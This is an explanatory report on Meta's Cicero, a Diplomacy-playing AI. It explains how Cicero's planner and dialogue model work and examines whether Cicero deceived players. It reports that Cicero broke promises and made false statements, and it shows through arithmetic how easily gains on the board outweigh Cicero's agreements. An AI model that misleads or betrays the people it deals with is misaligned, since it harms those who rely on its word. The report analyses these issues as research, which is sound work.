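# Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI: how it negotiated, whether it deceived, and what it shows about manipulation by narrow agents

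## The game of Diplomacy and why it was hard for AI

Cicero is a program that Meta published in November 2022. It plays the board game Diplomacy at the level of strong human players, using a language model to write its messages and a planning algorithm to pick its moves. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, its makers, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, described its dialogue as largely honest. Critics found broken promises and false statements in the records of its games, and the two sides disagree about whether these amount to deception.

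### The rules

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy, a board game without dice, in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. Seven players each take one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A player may keep one unit, either an army or a fleet, for each centre they hold. Every power starts with three centres and three units, except Russia, which starts with four of each, so 12 centres begin without an owner. Players usually take these within the first few moves, after which a power can grow only by taking centres from another. A player who reaches 18 centres wins outright.

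Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn, and centres change hands only after the fall turn. A turn opens with negotiation, which in Cicero's online games was five minutes of typed private messages, each between two players. Then all seven players submit their orders at the same time, one per unit, without seeing anyone else's. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the official rulebook, players may tell each other whatever they like, and no agreement is binding. The publisher's *Quick Start Rules* adds that lying is part of the game, but a player who lies all the time will run out of allies. Players call the game with negotiation full-press. In no-press games, players may not talk and can signal to each other only through their moves.

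Players need allies because of how combat works. Every unit has a strength of one, only one unit can stand in a region, and an attack succeeds only if it is stronger than the defence. So a lone army can never push out another lone army. It needs a second unit, which may belong to a different player, to give up its own move and support the attack, adding one to the attack's strength. The supporting unit must be able to reach the contested region itself, and its order must name the exact move it supports, or the support has no effect.

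Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate Cicero's training with an exchange between England, which has a fleet in the North Sea, and France, which has an army in Belgium. England offers to support the army where it stands. France replies that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move. If a German army were holding Holland without support and England had a second fleet in the English Channel, the result of France's agreed move would depend on the orders England wrote.

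| England's orders | Result |
|---|---|
| The North Sea fleet supports the move from Belgium to Holland | France attacks with strength 2 against 1. The German army must retreat and France takes Holland. |
| The North Sea fleet sails to Norway | France attacks with strength 1 against 1. The attack fails and the French army stays in Belgium. |
| The North Sea fleet attacks Belgium, with support from the Channel fleet | The French attack on Holland fails as before, and England hits Belgium with strength 2 against 1. France loses Belgium. |

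The conversation beforehand could be word for word the same in all three cases. Players call the third a stab. In that case, England withheld the help it had promised and also led France to weaken its own position. A unit ordered to move cannot receive support for holding its ground, so by trusting England and ordering the advance, France gave up any defensive support that a neighbouring French unit could have given Belgium.

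A player can also benefit from a lie without taking any territory. In one of the rulebook's examples, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay. Germany orders an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet from Kiel to Berlin. Neither can move, so Germany wastes the turn. But a plan can also fail when everyone keeps their word. If a German fleet attacks the North Sea while the English fleet there is supporting a French army, the attack cancels the support and the French army's move fails. All orders become public once they are in, so France can see that England did what it said.

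### The scoring

Few games reach 18 centres for anyone. Cicero's games stopped at the end of 1908, and if nobody had won by then, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their centres:

share = (own centres)² ÷ (sum of the squares of all seven players' centres)

Suppose a game ends with five survivors on 10, 8, 7, 5 and 4 centres. Squaring these gives 100, 64, 49, 25 and 16, which add up to 254. The leader scores 100/254, or 39.4%, and the others score 25.2%, 19.3%, 9.8% and 6.3%. An outright winner takes 100%. Seven equally good players would average one seventh each, about 14.3%, which is the baseline for judging any score.

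The shares always add up to 100%, so the seven players cannot all gain at once, but any two can gain at the expense of the others. If the leader and the second player each take one centre from the third, their shares rise to 45.1% and 30.2%, and the third player's drops to 9.3%. If the leader instead takes a single centre from the second player, its ally, the leader's share rises to 46.5%. By this measure, betrayal is worth slightly more to the leader than the joint attack, at least if the game ends there and the leader needs no further favours.

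### How programs learn to play

The rest of this report uses several terms from machine learning. A policy assigns a probability to each action a player might take in a given situation. For England's fleet above, it might give 70% to the support order and 30% to everything else. A value function is a learned estimate of the final score a player can expect from a position. In imitation learning, researchers fit a policy to records of human games so that it gives high probability to what people did. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, and actions that led to better results become more probable. Self-play is reinforcement learning against copies of the program itself. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, so it can also write text.

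In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues applied two of these methods to the silent form of the game. They trained an agent named DipNet to imitate players in more than 150,000 human games, and then trained a version of it further through self-play. Both versions beat the older programs, which followed hand-written rules. But in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues reported that the self-play version did better among other self-play agents and worse among agents that imitated people.

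### Where self-play stops working

Self-play is enough for Go, chess and heads-up poker, where there are two players and whatever one gains the other loses. Any such game that is finite and balanced has a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to pick each option at random a third of the time. Suitable self-play algorithms converge on such a strategy, given enough computing power. The program doesn't have to learn how people play, because no human habit can make the strategy lose on average.

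Cooperation removes that guarantee. Suppose England and France both border a German centre, and either could take it with the other's support. This works if France attacks and England supports, or the other way round. If both attack, they block each other, and if both support, there is no attack to support. So there are two equilibria, meaning arrangements in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Self-play will settle on one of them, but not necessarily the one that human players use. A program that has learned "France attacks, England supports" may then play France alongside a person who is used to England attacking and France supporting. Both attack and both fail, although each made the right move under the arrangement they had learned.

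The size of Diplomacy was evidently not the obstacle for AI, even though a player can have up to 17 units with about 26 legal orders each, and the number of possible combinations on a turn is often above 10<sup>20</sup>. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) built an agent, DORA, that learned from self-play alone. They first tested it on a two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and the enormous choice of orders but leaves nobody to ally with. Over 26 games against top players of that variant, DORA averaged 87% of the score, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

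In seven-player games, however, DORA scored only about 11%, less than an equal share, when one copy played against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games. SearchBot did even worse in the reverse arrangement, scoring 1.1% against six copies of DORA. The most telling comparison was between two versions of DORA, trained by the same method without human data but from different random starts. When one copy from either run played against six from the other, the lone copies scored 7.5% and 3.2%. A lack of skill is unlikely to explain both results. Bakhtin and colleagues offer the most likely explanation, which is that each run had arrived at its own set of conventions.

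A tournament with people supports the same conclusion. In 200 no-press games, each with one agent and six humans, DORA averaged 13% over its 50 games, while two agents whose training had penalised them for straying from human play averaged 26% and 27%. The gap is well outside the margins of error, which are three or four points. But 13% is close to an equal share among seven players, so self-play had given Bakhtin and colleagues an ordinary player of the full game, even though their agent had beaten experts decisively in the two-player version.

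Self-play was enough to reach superhuman performance in six-player poker, so the number of players is not what made Diplomacy hard for AI. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest in the Cicero paper that self-play worked in poker because the game offers few chances to cooperate.

All of this concerns Diplomacy played without messages. Once players can talk, the number of possible conventions becomes practically unlimited, because a language is itself a convention. If a program learned to communicate only with its own copies, nothing in its training would lead it to English, and agents in earlier experiments had completed their tasks in a code no human could read. Imitating human messages avoids this problem, but a program that only imitates tends to play worse than the people it learned from. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Each message it sent had to fit the position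 on the board, the two players' earlier messages, and the moves it was planning, and the recipient had good reason to be suspicious.

### Sincere promises and kept promises

The dispute over Cicero depends on the difference between promising a move insincerely and failing to make it, which ordinary talk about "breaking one's word" tends to blur. Players can promise a move they plan to make and then not make it, or promise a move they don't plan to make and then make it anyway, as England's promise to France shows.

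| | England orders the support | England orders something else |
|---|---|---|
| **England plans to support France when it promises** | Sincere and kept | Sincere but broken: a late message from Russia reveals a threat to Norway, and the fleet goes there |
| **England plans to seize Belgium when it promises** | Insincere but kept: Germany turns hostile, and England decides that it needs France after all | Insincere and broken: the stab, as planned |

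Only the bottom right-hand case is premeditated deception that England carried through. France may be unable to distinguish it from the case above, because in both England said one thing and did another.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a study of Cicero's play against people, defines deception more broadly than lying. The researchers count a commitment as broken if the move a player announced or agreed to is not among that player's final orders, whatever the reason. In one of their examples, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then sends the unit to Denmark to guard against France without telling England. They grant that Germany may not have meant to deceive, but still classify the case as deception because England is left with a false belief and may act on it. This definition is defensible, though others are possible. They use "lying"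 more narrowly, typically to mean saying what one knows to be false in order to mislead. The philosopher Marsili argues in *Lying by promising* that promises can be lies in this sense too, since someone who says "I promise that I will support you" can thereby also be asserting that they will.

Judging whether a promise was sincere takes different evidence from judging whether it was kept. Anyone can check whether a player kept a promise by comparing the messages with the published orders. Sincerity depends on what the player planned, and nobody else can see a human player's plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore asked their players to enter their intended moves before the talking began and to mark their own lies. Cicero's plan can be compared with its messages, because the program computed a set of planned moves and generated its messages from them. Meta's defence relied on this point.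 Answering questions online as MetaAI_Official, its team said that Cicero may change its mind about its moves but does not intentionally lie, thus conceding that it broke promises but denying that it made them insincerely.

Even full answers to both questions would miss some deception, because a player can mislead by keeping quiet or by choosing which true things to mention. Wongkamjan and colleagues say that some of the best Diplomacy players deliberately deceive others without ever saying anything untrue.

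## How Cicero chooses its moves

Cicero's moves are chosen by a planner, a separate part of the program that writes no text. The planner uses the board position, the players' recent orders and Cicero's conversations to predict a policy for each of the other six players for the current turn. It then picks a single set of orders for Cicero. It runs again whenever Cicero sends or receives a message.

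### The starting prediction

Cicero's planning starts from an anchor policy, the output of a neural network that Meta trained on human games to predict players' orders from the board, the recent moves and the messages. If Austria has just agreed to support an Italian attack, the anchor policy will tend to give a high probability to Austrian orders that include the support, because players in human games tend to give support after agreeing to it.

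A player with many units can combine their orders in too many ways for the planner to examine, so it works from a shortlist for each player. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the planner builds this list. It takes 30 sets of orders from the anchor, adds the 30 most likely of up to 1,024 from a second policy, and keeps the 35 that the anchor rates highest. The second policy, which comes from self-play and ignores the messages, is quicker to run and can supply strong moves that people seldom find.

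An agent that always played the anchor's favourite move would be easy to fool. Brown and colleagues show this with a position in which England's natural move was to carry an army by sea to Norway. The imitation model gave that move a probability of about 94%. Then Russia, which strongly preferred the army to go to Belgium, thanked England for agreeing to send it there. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave the move to Belgium 85%. This is probably because people rarely write such thanks without a real agreement, so the network had learned to treat them as evidence of the coming order. Meta's announcement of the program, *CICERO* (2022), has a similar example, in which a player gets the agent to leave Paris by saying how glad they are that it agreed to go.

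### Trading score against likelihood

Cicero's planner therefore weighs what the conversation suggests against what each player stands to gain. The method, piKL, comes from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also pays a penalty for straying from the anchor. The utility of a policy π is

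U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π, τ)

Here u(π) is the final score the player can expect from π, on a scale from 0 to 1, given what the others are likely to do. KL(π, τ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from the anchor policy τ. It is the sum of π(a) · ln(π(a)/τ(a)) over all actions a. The sum is zero if the two policies are the same, and it grows as π favours actions that are unlikely under τ. The anchor strength, λ, sets the size of the penalty.

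The policy with the highest utility gives each action a probability of

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each action's probability is its value on the right-hand side divided by the sum of those values for all actions, so the probabilities add up to 1. Q(a) is the average score for action a so far in the calculation. Each increase of λ in Q(a) multiplies the odds of choosing a over any alternative by *e*, about 2.7.

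Suppose England has a truce with a neighbour. The anchor gives "keep the truce" a probability of 0.8 and "attack" 0.2, while the expected scores are 0.15 for the truce and 0.20 for the attack. With λ at 0.1, the truce gets a weight of 0.8 × *e*<sup>1.5</sup>, or 3.59, and the attack gets 0.2 × *e*<sup>2</sup>, or 1.48, so the truce has 71% of the total weight. With λ at 0.01, the exponents become 15 and 20, and the attack is 37 times as likely as the truce.

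| Anchor strength λ | Keep the truce | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone, no planning | 80% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.001 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

In a real position, the two scores would depend on what the other players do. The attack might be worth 0.20 if the neighbour leaves the border open and much less if they defend it, and piKL has to calculate the neighbour's policy too. It therefore works in rounds. In each round it computes a new policy for every player against the average of the others' earlier policies, then blends the result into a running average. Jacob and colleagues proved that this process leads to an equilibrium. Because the utility includes the penalty, players at this equilibrium still partly follow their habits.

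### Why the anchor was needed

Jacob and colleagues tested whether the compromise reduced strength, human likeness or both. Using 226 human no-press games, they measured how often each agent's first choice matched the order a person had given. They also measured how well each agent scored against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it beat search without an anchor by roughly 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

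A light anchor thus made the agent no weaker and at most slightly stronger. In a mixed pool of eight agents, the anchored search agent averaged 32.9% of the score, compared with 31.3% for its closest rival without an anchor, with a standard error of 0.7 points on each. The stronger case for anchoring comes from its effect in training.

Self-play can drift away from human play as training goes on, even when it starts from a policy that imitates people. Bakhtin and colleagues found this in their 2022 no-press work with an agent called DNVI, which they trained without a penalty for departing from human play. Against a varied population of other programs, DNVI scored 15%, barely more than the 13% for DORA, which had trained from scratch. Two versions of Diplodocus, the agent that kept the penalty throughout training, scored 28% and 29%. This comparison probably overstates Diplodocus's advantage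 somewhat, since five of the eight programs in the population used the same planning method.

The games against people are less conclusive. A third kind of agent, BRBot, was trained to do as well as possible against pure imitators, with no penalty for departing from human play itself. It averaged 23% in the human tournament, only three or four points behind the two versions of Diplodocus, a gap too small to show which agent is stronger. Because BRBot also trained against a model of human players, its result is evidence that a program needs such a model, but leaves open whether piKL is the best way to use one. Three expert players who judged the games without knowing which agent was which all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. One of them wrote that DORA seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do."

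### Players who keep to habit and players who calculate

Some players do what the conversation suggests, and others make whatever move gains them the most on the board. A single λ would treat them all as equally close to the anchor, so Diplodocus used a variant called DiL-piKL (DiL stands for "distributional lambda"), which draws λ at random from a set of values in every round. Each value represents a type of player the planner might be facing.

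Cicero uses six equally likely values from 0.001 to 0.3, each larger than the last by the same factor. In the truce example, with the expected scores held fixed, the lowest value makes an attack almost certain, and the highest gives it a 23% probability. The average across all six is 68%. To do well against this mixture, a plan has to be reasonably safe whether the neighbour keeps the truce out of habit or will drop it for a small gain.

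Brown and colleagues also adjusted the values of λ to the position. They raised λ when the likely results of a turn varied widely, because they had informally observed that people in volatile positions seem to respond less to a given difference in expected score. On the first turn they multiplied it by ten, so that Cicero's openings and those it expected from others would be about as varied as human openings.

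### One conversation at a time

Diplodocus ran this calculation for all seven players at once. Brown and colleagues illustrate two reasons this doesn't work with private messages. First, if Cicero, playing Italy, discusses a move to Venice with Austria, the planner must not let France respond to a conversation it never saw. Second, Cicero can't see what other players have agreed. Germany may have promised to support France into either Ruhr or Munich. If the planner gives each destination a 50% chance and treats the two players' choices as independent, in half of the futures it considers, Germany supports a move that France does not make.

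Because players negotiate in private, the planner considers each of the other players separately. For Austria, for example, it computes an anchor from the messages between Cicero and Austria, then runs 256 rounds of DiL-piKL for those two. In each round, the policy from self-play supplies orders for the other five players.

The six predictions are separate, so they don't capture how France's and Germany's orders depend on each other. To restore that link, the planner draws 1,000 combinations of orders for the six players and weights each one. The weight is the combination's probability under a policy that models the players jointly, divided by its probability if they acted independently. This favors combinations in which Germany supports the move France is making over those in which their orders don't match.

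### How little a promise weighs

With this forecast in hand, the planner picks Cicero's own orders. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003

This is the piKL utility for a player who must choose one action. A policy that puts all its probability on action a diverges from the anchor by −ln τ(a). In the truce example, the truce scores 0.149 and the attack scores 0.195, so Cicero attacks.

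The rule has no term for promises. Cicero's messages can affect its choice only through τ, the prediction of what a person would do after such a conversation. Suppose Cicero has agreed to a truce, and τ therefore makes keeping it 99 times as likely as attacking. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, and multiplying by 0.003 gives 0.014. Cicero attacks if the value function puts the attack more than 0.014 above the truce, which is about a tenth of the average score in a game, 0.143. Because the rule uses a logarithm, stronger commitments raise this threshold only a little. At odds of a million to one, it is still only 0.041.

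An amount like 0.014 is small in Diplomacy. At the start of the game, the estimated value of a player's position typically varies by about 0.05 depending on the outcome of a single turn. In the earlier scoring example, the leader with 10 centres gained 1.4 percentage points more by taking one centre from its ally than by joining the ally in an attack on the third player. That difference is almost exactly the break-even point.

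The anchor also helps choose the 35 candidate moves, so a conversation can make a betrayal so improbable that the planner never evaluates it. If the adjustments for volatile positions and the first turn also apply to Cicero's own λ, they would shift the threshold in those cases. Because u estimates the final score, a truce that protects a border can easily be worth more than an attack even without the anchor. Brown and colleagues say the small λ makes Cicero prefer moves consistent with the dialogue when several have similar values, but the arithmetic shows that those values must be fairly close.

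Russia's false thanks are an argument for the low setting of λ. After that message, the model gave Belgium 85%, leaving at most 15% for Norway. If Norway had all of that, the conversation favoured Belgium by less than six to one, which a λ of 0.003 turns into an advantage of 0.005. Cicero would therefore still go to Norway if that move were only slightly better on the board. The rule does not distinguish between a commitment Cicero made and one another player invented, since both affect it by changing the anchor. Raising λ would have made Cicero more faithful to its agreements but also easier to talk into a blunder. A separate penalty for departing from its own stated plans could have avoided this trade-off, but Cicero's rule has none.

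The planner also mostly models other players as sticking more closely than Cicero does to the moves the conversation suggests. It uses six values of λ to predict them, of which one is lower than Cicero's own 0.003, one is about the same and four are higher, the highest by a factor of a hundred. In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues explain that they wanted dialogue to have more influence on the predictions of other players' moves, while leaving Cicero free to deviate where the most likely human move was a poor one.

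### Replanning with every message

Cicero's planner gave past dialogue little weight. This had little effect when Cicero made a promise, because the planner had just picked the promised move as the best available, but it mattered if something changed before the deadline. An average game had 292 messages, or about 18 in each of the 16 turns of a full game, and any of them could lead to a new plan. Cicero submitted its latest plan when the turn ended.

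Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England. Cicero has just proposed ending the fight, and the researchers compare three replies from England.

| England's reply | Cicero's forecast and plan |
|---|---|
| England will leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. | The planner gives an 85% chance that England withdraws. The French fleet pulls back as agreed, and the armies begin to leave the coast. |
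| England refuses, since France has been fighting it all game and might stab it. | The planner puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%. The fleet attacks Edinburgh, and the armies stay to guard the coast. |
| England will leave if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. | The fleet pulls back, but the armies stay, because moving them would leave France too exposed. |

In the third case the planner rejects part of the offer, even though Cicero has no component that labels incoming messages as true or false. A message shifts the anchor, and piKL then shifts the forecast back towards moves that would benefit the sender. If keeping a promise would hurt England, piKL lowers the predicted chance that England will keep it, whether or not England was sincere.

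In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) later used Cicero's value function to help detect deceptive proposals, a check that Cicero's own planner did not make. For each message in which one player asks another to make a certain move, they computed three quantities. "Bait" is what the recipient gains by going along if the proposer keeps their word. "Switch" is what the recipient loses by going along if the proposer does something else. "Edge" is what the proposer gains if the recipient goes along while the proposer follows a different plan. They fed these numbers and the wording of the message into a classifier, and tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, including 80 that the senders had marked as lies. When the classifier flagged a message, it was right 95% of the time, though this figure doesn't measure how many lies it missed.

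The speed of the games weakened the connection between Cicero's plans and its messages slightly further. Turns lasted five minutes and a message took 10 to 30 seconds to generate, so Brown and colleagues gave each of Cicero's six conversations its own machine and used another to update the orders. A new message interrupted only the machine that handled its sender. Cicero could therefore finish a message to England using a plan that did not account for what Russia had written seconds before. The component that decided when to write also looked at the board and the conversation but not at the planned moves, so a mid-turn change of plan did not in itself cause Cicero to warn anyone.

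### Where the expected scores come from

All these calculations rely on the value function, and Meta could not get a good one from human games alone. The human games provided only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is weak evidence about any one mid-game position. Self-play can generate as many games as needed, but a realistic simulation would have to include the conversations, which would have taken an enormous amount of computation.

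Meta's solution was to leave out the talk and keep its traces. In human games, players who have made a private agreement give orders that fit together, so a network that learns to predict all seven players' orders jointly will pick up the fit without reading any messages. A variant called CoShar piKL, for "correlated and shared", uses this joint prediction as its anchor:

π(a₁, …, a₇) ∝ τ(a₁, …, a₇) · exp([Q₁(a₁) + … + Q₇(a₇)] / λ)

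Here a₁ to a₇ are the seven players' actions and Q₁ to Q₇ are their expected scores. If the anchor treated the players as independent, the formula would reduce to ordinary piKL for each player. With 35 options per player there are more than 60 billion combinations, so in training Meta used an approximation that samples a small number of them and improves the policy in small steps.

Brown and colleagues tested whether the joint anchor made a difference. Against six programs that coordinated their orders, an agent with the new value function scored 55%, compared with 47% for one whose value function came from self-play with independent players. Against programs that acted independently, the new agent scored 22% and the other 26%. The method helps when players coordinate, as people who can talk generally do. In simulated games against six imitation agents, Cicero's average score fell from 32.0%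 to 25.8% when it used a value function trained only on human games.

### The one-turn horizon

The planner looks one turn ahead and relies on the value function for everything after that. The value function takes the board and recent orders as input, but no messages. It therefore gives two positions with the same board and recent orders the same value, even if Cicero reached one by breaking a promise and the other without promising anything. It can reflect how attacking a neighbour usually harms Cicero's prospects, since the attack shows in the orders and human players tend to hit back, but it can't account for the further harm from breaking a promise.

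Cicero does react to that consequence once it occurs. If the victim sends an angry message on the next turn, this changes the anchor, and the planner forecasts hostility. But Cicero does not account for this hostility when it chooses the attack. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasons about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and does not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game. When Cicero discusses moves for later turns, those moves come from a model that imitates people, and the planner has not evaluated them.

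The experts who reviewed the no-press games noticed something similar in one version of Diplodocus, which also searched one turn ahead and chose its own moves with an even smaller λ of 0.0001. One expert liked cooperating with it best of all the agents, but said it seemed to "reassess alliances every turn" and so sometimes abandoned a partnership before the benefits had justified the effort of building it. Another saw the version trained with stronger anchoring leave a weak ally alone, although it had units next to centres it could easily have taken. Each expert had only seven games per agent to judge from, and they disagreed on much else, including whether the first version was very strong or very weak.

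## How planned moves become messages

Cicero gives its language model the planner's decisions as an intent, a list of planned orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. The model then writes a message in English that fits those orders. In Meta AI's example, Cicero is playing France and plans for England to support its move into Burgundy. The message might then ask England for that support this turn.

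Every message goes through the same stages. One model determines whether Cicero should write to a given player. The planner supplies the intent, the language model writes several candidate messages, and filters discard those that look wrong or unwise. Meta's claim that Cicero was honest depends mainly on the intent, because the orders it lists for Cicero this turn are the ones Cicero currently plans to submit.

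### The language model

Meta started from R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. R2C2 had already learned general English by restoring damaged passages of internet text. Meta then trained it on games from webDiplomacy.net, 40,408 of which included conversation, with 12,901,662 messages in all. Meta set aside 20,563 of these messages for testing and trained the model on the rest.

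Meta trained the model to predict each message from what its sender could see at the time, including the board, recent orders and the sender's conversations with all six other players. The input also gave the sender's skill rating, from 1 to 5. In live games Meta always set the rating to 5 so that the model would imitate roughly the best fifth of players.

The input is limited to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). According to MetaAI_Official, this usually leaves room for only a few turns of conversation, and the model that predicts orders from dialogue has a similar limit. A promise from early in the game can therefore drop out of both models' input and then have no direct influence on what Cicero writes or plans.

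Cicero's first message of a game was particularly hard to generate because there was no earlier conversation to build on. Brown and colleagues therefore inserted two messages written by Diplomacy experts into the input, as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the resulting messages in 73% of cases.

This training produces a model that writes like a human player, but it doesn't connect the messages to Cicero's own plan. To learn that connection, the model needed examples of messages paired with plans.

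### Labelling old messages with plans

The game records contain messages and final orders, but no plans. Bakhtin and colleagues did not simply use the final orders instead, because the sender may have been lying or a later message may have changed the sender's mind.

Suppose that in an old game England promised to support France's move from Belgium to Holland, then attacked Belgium. Pairing the promise with England's final orders would give the model an example of a player offering support while planning an attack. With enough such examples, the model would learn to write false offers of support whenever Cicero's planner chose an attack.

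Bakhtin and colleagues therefore defined a message's intent as the orders its sender and recipient would most likely give, in this turn and the next few, if neither wrote anything more. They trained another network, the intent model, to predict these orders from the board and the conversation. To label a message, they cut the conversation off at that point and added two invented messages, one from each player, saying "I've entered those orders." This made the model more likely to predict the orders under discussion.

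Labels can change within a single conversation. The label for England's first offer to France has the French army staying in Belgium with English support. The label for England's second message, sent after France's correction, contains the move to Holland and the matching support order.

To test the labels, the researchers took 194 messages and wrote down the orders each one referred to. They then counted how often the intent model's predictions included those orders. A basic version of the model succeeded for 77% of messages. Starting from a network that had already learned to predict Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%, and adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%. Finally, removing suspected lies from the intent model's training data raised it to 97%.

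The final step accounts for only about eight messages in a test of this size. The test is also fairly lenient, because a label passes if it includes the orders mentioned in the message, even if the rest of the label is wrong. Still, the test shows that the labels followed what people wrote much more closely than the basic version did.

### The lie score

Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so Brown and colleagues needed an indirect way to find them. They used the fact that players who have been deceived tend to complain. For each turn, they computed

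lie score = max<sub>i,j</sub> Σ<sub>m</sub> P<sub>i→j</sub>(m | next position, this turn's dialogue)

Here m runs over a list of accusations such as "you lied to me last turn". P<sub>i→j</sub> is the probability that player i sends that accusation to player j at the start of the next turn. The probabilities come from a language model trained on the same kind of games but without intents. The formula adds the probabilities of all the accusations for each pair of players and takes the highest total.

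Suppose England promises France support and then attacks Belgium. The language model might give a total probability of 4% to an accusation from France to England, compared with 0.1% if England had kept its word. The score depends only on how likely an accusation would be, so France doesn't have to make one in the game. Brown and colleagues removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the rest a "truthful" subset.

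The score is better at finding mismatches between words and orders than at finding lies. If England sincerely promised support but then had to defend Norway, France might complain as much as if England had lied. A lie that its victim would never notice gets a low score and stays in the data. The researchers chose the 5% cut-off, so it doesn't measure how often people lie in Diplomacy.

These weaknesses matter less for labelling than they would for detecting lies. The intent model had to learn which orders a conversation implies, and a sincere promise that the player later breaks is as misleading a training example as a lie.

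### Which model learned from the truthful subset

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) criticises Cicero's honesty and says that Meta trained it "on a 'truthful' subset of the dataset". The quoted words come from the paper by Bakhtin and colleagues, where they describe only the intent model, which labelled the training messages and played no part in live games.

The dialogue model, which wrote Cicero's messages, was also trained on the lies. Brown and colleagues say that they trained it on all the messages except the 20,563 they had set aside, and that the intent model labelled every message in the training data. They don't mention removing lies from the training data for the model behind the anchor policy either. Doing so would have made little sense, because the planner has to predict when people will break their word.

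Consistent with this account, Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on Cicero, says in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that the language model had to "overcome the density of human lying in the training data".

The labels made those lies mostly harmless, at least with respect to current orders. When England falsely promises support, the message's label contains the support order, because that is what the message is about. The dialogue model therefore learns to offer support when the intent contains a support order, just as it would from a sincere promise.

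This protection covers only what the labels contain. A player who lies about an order may also invent a reason for it, profess loyalty or make a claim about someone else. None of this appears in the label, so the model learned it as an ordinary part of how people write.

The labels are also least useful for plans to attack the recipient. Players rarely tell someone they are about to attack them, so the training data contains few messages with an openly hostile intent. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero's hostile plans sometimes gave the dialogue model inputs unlike its training data. Its messages were probably less reliable in these cases, where a false statement would also do the recipient the most harm.

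### Choosing the intent in a live game

In live games, the planner takes over from the intent model. In the intent, Cicero's own orders for the current turn are always the single set that the planner has just chosen.

Meta could have designed this differently, for instance by giving the dialogue model a false set of orders whenever that looked likely to help Cicero. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an outside analysis, quotes Adam Lerer of the Cicero team as saying that they abandoned deception because Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying". The quote doesn't make clear whether the team ever built a deceptive version, but Lerer's explanation fits the planner's one-turn horizon.

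Cicero chooses the recipient's part of the intent differently. The planner forecasts what the recipient will do, and an imitation intent model predicts the orders that a human player would probably write about at this point in the conversation. Cicero considers only sets of orders that are at least a tenth as likely as the top choice in each prediction. From these, it picks the set that gives it the highest expected score. If no set qualifies, it uses the imitation intent model's top choice.

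Suppose Cicero is playing France and plans to move to Holland. The planner gives a 60% chance that England's fleet will sail to Norway, 25% that it will support the French move, and 2% that it will abandon the North Sea. The last option falls below the 6% threshold. If the other two are also plausible topics of conversation, and Cicero's expected score is 0.18 with English support and 0.15 without it, the intent will include the support. Cicero will then probably ask England for support, although the planner gives the move to Norway a higher probability.

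This half of the intent is therefore a proposal that Cicero chooses for its own benefit. England's interests affect the choice only through the planner's forecast, so an offer that would clearly hurt England tends to fall below the threshold. Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Much of that helpfulness must come from this step, because no part of the calculation rewards Cicero for the other player's gains.

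The intent also covers later moves, up to and including the next movement turn. In a fall turn, for example, it includes any retreats, the winter adjustments and the following spring's moves. To save time, Brown and colleagues took these later moves from the imitation intent model, which continues from the planned orders for the current turn.

That model learned from labels meant to reflect the moves people wrote about, whether or not they later made them. If many players promise help next spring to placate a neighbour, the model will learn to predict such help. Cicero may then promise help next spring because a person in its position would, even though the planner has not evaluated the offer and will choose Cicero's orders afresh when spring comes.

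### What the honesty measure covered

Noam Brown, answering a question as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero always gives the dialogue model "the action it actually intends to take". The published design supports this, but the claim covers only part of what a player might infer from a message.

| Content of the message | Where it came from | Connection to Cicero's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero's orders this turn | The planner | The same as the plan when Cicero generated the message |
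| The recipient's orders this turn | The planner's forecast and the imitation intent model | A proposal that would help the plan succeed |
| Both players' moves up to the next movement turn | The imitation intent model | Follows on from this turn's orders, but the planner has not evaluated it |
| Moves and alliances further ahead | The dialogue model | None |
| Other players' plans, and what they have told Cicero | The dialogue model | None |
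| Reasons, feelings and declarations of trust | The dialogue model | None |
| Personal facts | The dialogue model | None |

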